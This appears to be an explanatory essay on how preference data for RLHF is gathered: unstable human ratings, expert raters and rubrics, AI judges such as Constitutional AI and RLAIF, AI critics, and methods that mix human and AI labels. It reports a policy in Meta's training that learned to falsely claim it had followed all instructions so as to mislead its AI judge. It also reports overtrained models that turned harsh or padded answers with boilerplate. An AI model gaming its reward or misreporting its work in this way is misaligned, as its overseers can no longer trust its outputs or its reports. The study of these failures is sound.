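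A stricter analysis kept 44 cases in which a person had given different scores to the same response to the same prompt from the same model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", the model's reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. One person gave an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching both 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

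The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to cases that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, not to all labels. The classification also depended on their own judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

Another problem is that some of these cases may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM asked people to rate two responses from the same model, and two samples from one model can be identical. Some of the published examples appear to be cases of this. One person thanked the model for its advice and gave 100 and 50 to the same reply about investing, and that exchange is unlikely to have happened twice. The rater may have moved the two sliders apart because they seemed to be expected to pick a winner. The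 scores would still be a bad measurement, but they wouldn't show a change of mind. The greeting is a better example of a repeat over time, because its three scores must come from at least two separate turns.

### The same request in different words

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one request was more harmful. For the equivalent pairs, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One rater scored a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In 7.9% of the paired ratings for the other four pairs, the less harmful request scored more than 15 points higher.

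One equivalent pair was about how to find security flaws in an app. For 22.2% of raters, the two scores were more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual differences cancelled out, as the noise view predicts. For the reactor pair, however, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and adding more raters would not remove that gap.

It is less clear whether the reactor gap is an error. The higher-scoring version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other presents the aim as getting more power out of the reactor, and a reasonable person might find the first more sinister. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. No requests were repeated exactly, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 16.7% comes from wording and how much would appear if people rated an identical request twice. A follow-up survey found a clear wording effect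 on one of two pairs, but it had only 15 participants.

### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

Averaging works badly if inconsistent raters also lean in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that they do. For each PluriHarms rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from random groups of that rater's scores

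Raters with a below-median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the others. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen raters in advance.

Despite its name, the ratio compares a person's scores for different requests, not repeated ratings of the same one, and PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild requests with severe ones. A rater who gives 10 to a mild request about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one has high variance within that theme, while a rater who gives both 90 has none but is arguably worse. The correlation may therefore partly reflect a difference between strict raters who treat a whole topic as off limits and lenient raters who judge case by case.

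Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated majority votes by five raters, with scores split at 50 into harmful and not harmful. Their headline result is that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority on 18.6% of requests, but the detailed results show a smaller effect. Drawing only on the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 majorities (11.3%), and drawing only on the less consistent half changed 11. Only the sum of the two comes close to 18.6%. PluriHarms is also weighted towards borderline requests, where a five-person majority flips easily, so ordinary data would probably show fewer flips.

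The larger gap is that they did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering would improve one.

### Repeating a pairwise choice

Both datasets record scores, whereas preference training mostly uses choices between two responses, which may be easier to repeat. There is little direct evidence on this. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Strong preferences held up better than weak ones, but with so few repeats, the difference could easily be due to chance. Because of this difference, the researchers built their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 pairs.

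If we ignore ties, a 68% repeat rate fits both the noise view and Converse's model:

- Noise: every rater has a preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time, so the two answers match in 0.80² + 0.20² = 68% of cases.
- Non-attitudes: 36% of judgments never change and 64% are coin tosses, so the answers match in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.50 = 68% of cases.

Asking a third time would not distinguish the two accounts, since both predict three identical answers in 52% of cases. Their predictions for four identical answers differ only slightly, at 41% and 44%.

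People can be much more consistent on the same kind of test when they are asked a different question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were, not which was better. Their answers were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. This suggests that some of the instability in preference labels comes from asking which response is better, although the tests also used different people and texts.

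General preferences seem fairly stable as well. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still applied. People may easily endorse their own words, though, and 47% made edits when given the chance, mostly small ones. But stable general preferences may not predict concrete choices well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared PRISM participants' stated priorities with the responses they rewarded. On average, the priorities were almost unrelated to text measures designed to capture the same qualities.

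### Disagreement worth keeping

A rater can have stable preferences and still disagree with everyone else. Some researchers argue that developers should preserve this kind of disagreement because it reflects different values. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms for that purpose. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predict individual people's harm scores from example ratings. Its average error was 25.4% of the scale's width when the examples were ratings aggregated across people, and fell to 19.3% when they were the person's own ratings.

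Predictions of a rater's scores improve when they draw on that person's other scores. This counts against the idea that the ratings are mostly random, since random scores can't be used to predict one another. Some of the improvement may come just from learning that a person tends to use the high or low end of the scale. Raters' demographic and psychological traits help much less. On their own, they explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, compared with 27.3% for features of the request.

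One way to preserve disagreement is to train a model that adapts to each rater. Kirk and colleagues tested P-DPO, a version of DPO that gives each rater i a learned vector, which the model receives ahead of the prompt:

eᵢ = V × wᵢ

V is a set of components that all raters share, and wᵢ is the rater's own mix of them. Training adjusts the vectors and the model together to minimise

α × loss(using eᵢ) + (1 − α) × loss(using e₀)

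where e₀ is a generic vector for people the model has no data on, and α sets how much weight the personal version gets. Raters with opposite tastes then no longer have to cancel each other out.

Kirk and colleagues trained a personalised model on PRISM and invited 530 of the original participants back to compare it with three other models, without telling them which was which. Participants preferred the personalised model's first response in 31.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% for a model trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled ratings, 22.0% for the original model, and 17.7% for a model with personal information in its prompt. After full conversations, the personalised model scored only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from the pooled data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* suggests a reason. It found stable differences in what PRISM participants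 rewarded, but short rating histories gave poorly reproducible estimates for any one person.

Whether to preserve disagreement also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's judgment, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority to decide. A developer can treat a rater who consistently disagrees as having misread the instructions if it only wants its own policy applied, but not if raters are there to represent the public.

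### Noise models, inattention and cost

Defenders of the noise view can reply that richer models already account for such labels. A model that estimates each rater's reliability and includes a term for items on which everyone is erratic would give little weight to uninformative labels. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view. They answer that the four types of label need different treatments but a single noise model would not distinguish them, and that the errors tend in one direction.

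On pure non-attitudes, the noise view has the better of the argument. Suppose that 30% of raters have no opinion and toss a coin, while the rest prefer response A 80% of the time. A then gets

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 71%

of the labels. This is the same result as a 15% flip rate, and A still wins. If nobody has an opinion, the labels split evenly and the reward model learns, correctly, that neither response is preferred.

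Raters without a preference can change which response wins if they do not choose at random. Suppose 30% of raters have no preference between responses A and B, and 80% of the rest prefer A. If those without a preference all pick the longer response, and that is B, A's share falls to 56%. If they make up 40% of raters, A's share falls to 48% and B wins. The dispute is therefore largely about whether raters without a preference choose at random or share a response to length or wording.

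Another reply is that the raters were not paying attention, which probably explains some of the swings on borderline requests but does not easily explain why one wording of the reactor request scored 15 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Li and colleagues had dropped eight participants who failed such checks, and the rest were evidently reading, since they gave clearly harmful requests an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones 6.6. However, the median participant finished in 65 minutes, which leaves at most 26 seconds per request, and a tired person can still get the obvious cases right.

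The practical objection to checking whether labels are stable is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that basic checks add 5–10% to a labelling budget. On a $5,000 project with 10,000 labels, repeating 5% of the items costs another $250. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who is guessing but not to rank the others. A rater with a true consistency of 75% could easily score between 60% and 90% on 20 repeats. Adding reworded items raises the extra cost to 15–25%, and full validation with delayed retests and interviews raises it to 50% or more. Liu and colleagues describe methods for choosing which comparison to show to which rater so that each label is as informative as possible. A developer might use a similar approach to decide which items to repeat.

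Letting raters say that they are unsure takes almost no effort. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it, noting that survey answers shift dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose "about the same" for 148 of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept, where a scale without a midpoint would have forced them to pick a winner.

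## The view that raters need domain expertise

An attentive, consistent rater with firm preferences can still be wrong for lack of knowledge. People now use chatbots to draft contracts and review medical charts, and most raters cannot tell whether the results are sound. On this view, developers should pay raters who have the relevant expertise. Some of the strongest advocates sell this service, including Surge AI, which supplies expert labels to AI developers. It argues that raters who only glance at a response can notice its polish but cannot verify its claims.

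### When more votes make the label worse

Missing knowledge can make a majority vote backfire in the same way as a shared bias. If five independent raters are each right 40% of the time, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.40³ × 0.60² + 5 × 0.40⁴ × 0.60 + 0.40⁵ = 0.32

If raters comparing two responses are each right less than half the time, with equal accuracy and independent errors, their majority vote is less accurate than any one of them. A single specialist who is right 80% of the time is therefore more accurate than the majority vote of any number of these raters.

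Raters who guess between two responses are right half the time, so raters who are right only 40% of the time must be following a cue, such as confidence or length, that favours the wrong answer. This may happen on only some questions, which makes it hard to spot. Suppose 80% of pairs are easy and raters judge them correctly 90% of the time, but they judge the remaining, hard pairs correctly only 40% of the time. Taking the majority vote of five raters increases overall accuracy from 80% to 86%, so voting seems to work, but it reduces accuracy on the hard pairs from 40% to 32%.

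Surge AI gives an example from LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbot answers. An answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one beat an answer that correctly explained the difference. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's area of about 64. Surge thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident.

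Anyone with a calculator could have caught that mistake, so it shows carelessness as much as a lack of expertise. The errors in another of Surge's examples took more expertise to catch. A user asked how to repair their dopamine receptors, and one model produced a neatly formatted essay with a PubMed citation after every claim. Specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience found that the links led to real papers on unrelated subjects, and that some of the advice would have made the problem worse.

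Surge also reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If Surge was right each time, the voters did worse than chance. But Surge has a commercial interest in that finding and does not explain how it chose the votes, and some of the disagreements may have been about taste.

### What experts do

The smallest change is to keep the comparison task and replace the raters with qualified ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia did this for about 40,000 pairs of responses. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. They could search the web but not use language models.

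Three to five people judged each pair, and Nvidia kept the three judgments that agreed most. This filter removes careless answers, but it also removes the judgment of a rater who is the only one of five to notice an error. Agreement after filtering was very high, with a weighted kappa of about 0.89 for science and 0.90 for code. The general pool, which had lower entry requirements, also reached 0.90, so the high agreement is not evidence that the specialists knew more.

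An expert may study two answers for an hour and report only that A is better, so a comparison captures little of what the expert knows. Experts can instead check an answer step by step. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, hired experts in 30 college subjects to examine answers to exam questions with images. They checked responses whose final choice matched the answer key, and found flawed reasoning so often that the team discarded 40% of the examples. An expert who finds an error can also correct it, and the developer can then train the model to imitate the corrected answer or to prefer it to the original.

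If all of the model's answers are poor, an expert can write a reference solution from scratch. A reference solution can also be the basis for a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to turn each reference solution into 7 to 20 criteria, because human-written rubrics in medicine and science were scarce.

### From a criterion to a reward

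An expert writes a rubric once, and an AI judge can then apply it to any number of responses. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,100 legal and financial questions with rubrics that 182 professionals wrote for Scale AI. In one question, a police officer in New Hampshire searched a man's house without a warrant and arrested him for filming the search. The man faces a felony wiretapping charge, and his lawyer wants the best defence strategy before trial.

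Each criterion carries a weight from −10 to 10. A response earns 10 points for citing a particular appeals court ruling, 7 for pointing out that a driveway is often open to public view, and 3 for suggesting a talk with the prosecutor before filing a motion. Mentioning stock defences such as the right to a speedy trial carries a weight in the harshest range, −8 to −10, although a lay reader might think a response that lists them is thorough.

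The AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of the positive criteria

Suppose the rubric contained only those four criteria, and listing the stock defences carried a penalty of 8 points. A response that cites the ruling, suggests the talk and lists the stock defences would score (10 + 3 − 8) / 20 = 0.25. Without the list, it would score 0.65.

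A second expert reviewed each rubric, and independent experts later endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. The review still missed some overlap between criteria, which the guidelines forbid. At least four criteria in the wiretapping rubric make some version of the point that the officer could not expect privacy, so one argument can count several times. The chosen AI judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.60 against 0.59. That is a good result for the judge, but it also means that two experts often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion.

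PRBench only tests models. To train one, a developer uses the judge's verdicts as the reward. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, describe how Meta did this for requests with many instructions:

1. Experts hired through Surge wrote thousands of rubrics, and Meta trained a model on them to write rubrics for new requests.
2. Experts marked which criteria various responses met and explained why. Meta trained an AI judge on these verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.52 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
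3. The policy answered a request, and the judge checked the answer against each criterion.
4. The policy received a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

One rubric for a list of hikes in the Ozarks had seven criteria. A response met six of them but missed the seventh because it made its headings bold without also italicising and underlining them. Its reward would be 0 under an all-or-nothing rule and 0.86 under a rule that rewards the share of criteria met. When Meta tried both rules, the all-or-nothing reward raised the model's score on Meta's benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, while the fractional one raised it to only 53.6%. The benchmark counts only perfect responses, which favours the stricter rule.

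Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, chose the fractional reward for a project at Surge. Their rubrics were longer, typically with 19 criteria, and their small model met 57.9% of the criteria before training. If its successes were independent, it would satisfy a whole 19-item rubric about once in 30,000 attempts, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never give it anything to learn from. After training on about 900 prompts, it met 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by a model about 60 times larger without this training. These figures come from a single training run, and the study did not compare its rubrics with ones written by non-experts.

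The AI judge can undermine a good rubric. In Meta's early runs, the policy learned to add claims that it had followed all the instructions, which misled the judge. Meta trained a better judge and added a criterion against such claims. At Surge, rubric writers test every criterion on the judge before using it. When one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, the judge flagged the phrase "his heart", so the writer defined alliteration more precisely.

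### The market for expert raters

According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a 2026 report by The Verge and New York Magazine, developers had begun to worry that chatbots trained on ratings were good at sounding clever but too unreliable for much real work. Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. To create similar tests for other work, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what a good job looks like.

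Much of the hiring goes through intermediaries. Mercor, founded in 2023, first matched overseas engineers with technology companies, then switched to training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. It says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and it was valued at $10 billion in 2025. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists among the people such platforms recruit.

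Pay for expert raters varies widely. Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour in their project, and in October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, based on the job board's own data, shows that median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Workers may earn less than the advertised rates if projects stop or tasks run out.

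Platforms check expertise mainly through credentials. For PRBench, Scale AI required a law degree for the legal questions and, for the financial ones, a master's degree, a professional finance qualification or at least six years' experience. It also checked CVs and set a qualification test. An AI system interviewed one Mercor recruit about her CV, and she then had to accept a background check and monitoring software. Such checks can show that someone has the right training, but not that they will take care over each task or obey a ban on using AI.

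### Cost, scarcity and narrow coverage

Experts are expensive. In an example labelling budget from Ghafouri and colleagues, each label cost 50 cents. A comparison that takes a $250-an-hour expert 15 minutes costs $62.50, or 125 times as much. Supporters reply that a rubric spreads the cost. If the expert spends two hours writing one, it costs $500, but a developer who uses it to score 100 responses pays $5 for each, plus the cost of the AI judge. The developer can also reuse the rubric for the next model. Mehta and colleagues add that their approach needed only about 900 examples.

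Wang and colleagues point out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists, even though they could have used their own models, the strongest available, as raters. This suggests that the companies thought the specialists' data was worth the price, though it doesn't show that they were right.

Paying well does not always solve the shortage of experts. Yasunaga and colleagues describe finding suitable ones as a key challenge, even at the rates they paid. One response is to have models write the rubrics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic method from Handshake AI. Its scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best alternative's did. This comparison still treats the experts' rubrics as the standard.

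Supporters of experts answer that models often miss what matters in a response. In *RubricBench* (2026), AI judges reached about 85% accuracy with human-written rubrics, and Mehta and colleagues put the gap between human and model-written rubrics at roughly 27 points. Relying on models also risks circularity. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test in the ProfBench project in which a model gave inflated scores when it graded responses against its own rubrics. ProfBench banned its 38 experts from using language models. As a compromise, Meta has experts write enough rubrics to train a model that writes the rest.

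Expert knowledge is also narrow. PRBench's 1,100 questions span 114 countries, or fewer than ten per country on average, and an answer that is right in one place may be wrong in another. The wiretapping rubric awards 5 points for noting that New Hampshire's law differs from neighbouring Massachusetts's. Mehta and colleagues argue that the training generalises, because their model also improved by 8.4 points on Meta's benchmark and by 10.1 on another. Both benchmarks test how well a model follows instructions and keeps track of a conversation. Knowledge of New Hampshire law doesn't carry over to new tasks the way a habit of checking every requirement can.

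Even a qualified person may be assigned work outside their field. The Mercor recruit, whom the report calls Katya, was a content marketer. Her first project, writing model answers and detailed criteria for them, paused after two days, and Mercor then cancelled it. In her next project, she graded chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. A professional writer can judge a chatbot's tone but may not know what helps a language learner. One case cannot show how common such assignments are.

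Careful projects try to prevent this. PRBench's contributors wrote only about topics that matched their expertise, and Yasunaga and colleagues recruited separately for each of their 30 subjects. Surge, for its own chatbot ranking, Antidote, has experts grade answers to questions they asked weeks earlier, often when they already know the outcome, such as which fix worked for a programming problem. This gives raters something close to an answer key, but only for problems they have already faced.

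## The view that AI judges and automatic checks should do the rating

Experts are scarce and expensive, and developers already use AI judges to apply the rubrics that experts write. Some researchers would go further and take people out of most of the rating, partly to save money. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. An AI judge can also apply the same written rule to every response, and if the developer changes the rule, the judge can relabel the whole dataset without anyone having to hire more raters.

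Supporters also argue that people can no longer rate AI output alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) say that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. They add that models will keep getting better at finding errors, while human intelligence will not improve.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic was the first to try reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how the company trained a harmless assistant without asking people which responses were harmful. It started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and a "constitution" of 16 short principles. In the first phase, the assistant corrected itself:

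1. Anthropic gave the assistant a prompt designed to elicit harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant recommended an app.
2. Anthropic asked the assistant to criticise its response under a randomly chosen principle. It replied that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Anthropic asked for a revised response, and the assistant now advised against the idea.
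4. After four rounds of this for each prompt, Anthropic trained a fresh model to imitate the revisions, along with helpful responses to ordinary requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Large models did almost as well when Anthropic skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly.

In the second phase, an AI judge took over the raters' work:

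1. The newly trained model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate language model received the conversation, both responses and one principle. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The probabilities that this model assigned to the two options became the label.
4. Anthropic combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the mixture.
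5. It then trained the policy against the reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

People therefore still supplied all the helpfulness comparisons, wrote the principles and judged the finished models.

A probability carries more information than a bare choice. If the judge gives response A a probability of p, the loss becomes

loss = −p × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss on a single label is lowest when the reward gap equals log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.41 for p = 0.6 and 4.60 for p = 0.99. When Anthropic had the judge reason step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained models gave more extreme responses. Anthropic fixed this by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap for any label at or below 0.41.

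Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison probably favoured the new method. Anthropic's earlier raters had picked the more harmless response, which was often a canned refusal. For the new evaluation, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question, so they marked the older model down for behaviour that its raters had rewarded. Supporters can reasonably see this as an argument for written principles, since a company can edit a principle in minutes but has to collect human labels again.

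AI labels did not prevent models from learning to exploit their reward. With too much training, models became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### AI feedback against human feedback

Because Anthropic had mixed human and AI labels, its results could not show whether AI labels alone would match human ones. Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared them directly. For the same pairs of responses, they trained one reward model on the existing human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They showed the AI judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because judges can favour whichever response comes first or second. They then trained a much smaller model against each reward model, and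 people evaluated the results:

| Task and measure | Before this training | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose the AI-feedback model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue. Neither result differs significantly from an even split.

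The judge agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people on the same summarization dataset. The comparison favors the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident. The harmlessness result is more impressive, because the judge disagreed with more than a quarter of the human labels, yet training on its labels produced a more harmless model than training on the human ones. This suggests that some of the labels it disagreed with were wrong or at least unhelpful.

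The ties on the other two tasks are harder to interpret. Human evaluators chose between the outputs, so the results would not reveal an error that fools both people and the AI judge. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote less fluently. A blind comparison on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

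Larger judges agreed more often with the human labels on summaries, at 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for a medium one and 62.7% for the smallest. Even so, people preferred a policy trained with the smallest judge to the starting model 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model and having the judge score each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, then rescaled. With the smallest judge, people preferred the resulting policy to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time. A likely reason is that a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes.

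For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues still regard trained human experts as the gold standard.

### The mix of human and AI labels today

Lambert says that outsiders do not know the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. He says that, apart from preference labels, human effort now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Teams that are new to RLHF often use no human preference data of their own.

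Meta's 2025 project used experts to write rubrics and train the AI judge that applied them. The Skywork project, also from 2025, used its human labels to decide what the AI judges should label next. In each of eight rounds, the team tested its reward model on pairs that people had verified. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, the team looked up as many as eight similar pairs and had a group of AI judges label them. If the reward model was right with 90% confidence, the team looked up only one. The eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and people played no part in labelling the project's remaining pairs.

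Human and AI labels were not clearly separated even in those eight rounds. Liu, Zeng and colleagues let their raters consult language models, as long as a person made the final judgment, and counted the result as a human label.

### AI critics that help a human rater

A more cautious proposal keeps the human rater and adds an AI critic, a model that points out possible faults in a response. The idea is that checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by asking people to list the faults in summaries. Some summaries came from a model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. For each kind, one rater worked alone and another saw eight critiques from a model.

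Raters with critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. To check whether assisted raters were accepting any criticism shown to them, the people who had written the misleading summaries reviewed the raters' criticisms. They considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, against 73% without assistance, and the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Raters working alone found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted raters found fault with 78% and gave them 4.9. The work took about the same time with or without critiques.

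Saunders and colleagues also found that models could often tell that an answer was flawed but not explain why. They saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. A critic with this gap would leave the rater unaware of some flaws that the critic could detect.

OpenAI's next study used computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each bug, so that raters could later check whether a critique had caught it. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, on those rankings.

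CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred the model's to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they did not know some of the programming libraries.

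The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. There is good reason to keep the human rater, because when contractors edited the critic's draft, the result was more thorough than a human review and had fewer invented problems than the critic's own review.

In another test, OpenAI ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. This comparison exaggerates how much critiques help raters, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Raters saw no serious problem in about three quarters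 of those flagged answers.

Neither study trained a policy on the assisted labels to see whether it improved. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. The Skywork project saw gains when it gave human checkers guidelines and tools, which offers some indirect support for assisting raters. But the tools included search engines as well as AI assistants, and the experiment did not measure their effects separately.

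### Sending only the hard items to people

A developer can also let an AI judge label the easy pairs and pay people only for the rest. The difficulty is knowing which pairs are hard. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them:

1. A language model labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels.
2. For each pair, the developer calculates the reward of the response that the AI chose minus the reward of the one it rejected.
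3. If the difference is large and positive, the label fits the general pattern, and the developer keeps it.
4. If it is strongly negative, the label contradicts the pattern, and the developer reverses it without asking anyone.
5. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between. The developer trains a new reward model on their labels and the trusted AI labels, and repeats the process.

On two public datasets, combining AI labels for all pairs with human labels for a few matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on the fully human-labelled data. If a human label costs 50 cents and an AI label 5 cents, labelling 100,000 pairs by hand would cost $50,000, while AI labels for all of them and human labels for 7% would cost $8,500.

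Like cleaning human labels with reward models, this method catches occasional mistakes but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, because it only finds labels that clash with the judge's usual behaviour. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs out of 100,000. A check this small would expose a judge that got the task wrong but could easily miss a moderate bias.

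Another approach, from *Trust or Escalate* (2024), accepts a cheap model's verdict only when its estimated confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger model. The developer chooses a minimum rate of agreement with people, and the method sets the confidence threshold to meet it. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method exceeded that rate while judging almost 80% of the pairs. A developer could send the rest to human raters.

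This only works if confidence tracks accuracy. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator for the same system. On all four datasets tested, the system met its agreement target in a larger share of runs with this estimator than with earlier confidence measures.

A simpler signal is whether several AI judges agree. For a project on grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept only pairs on which three AI verdicts were unanimous. Where four human raters reached a consensus, it matched the AI verdict on 24 of the 31 unanimous pairs (77.4%) and the majority AI verdict on 11 of the 19 split pairs (57.9%). With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

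### Correcting biased AI labels with a few human ones

Routing spends human labels on individual hard cases. A small set of human labels can instead measure how far the AI judge is off on average, so that the developer can subtract the bias from everything else. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO:

corrected loss = average loss on AI labels − average of w × [loss(AI label) − loss(human label)]

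The first average covers a large set of pairs with only AI labels. The second covers a small set with both AI and human labels. The weight w adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the responses in the two sets. It is above 1 for pairs more typical of the large set than of the small one, and equals 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both.

Suppose an AI judge picks the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs of the same kind, the judge picks the longer response 69% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is 14 points, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected figure of 56% for the large set.

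When the judge and the human rater agree on a pair, the term in square brackets is zero, so only disagreements add noise to the correction. In the example, if the judge and the raters disagree on 15% of the 500 pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 using the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on a third of the pairs, the standard error rises to 2.5, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels. The error bounds that Xia and colleagues derive for training also grow with the rate of disagreement and shrink as the number of human labels increases.

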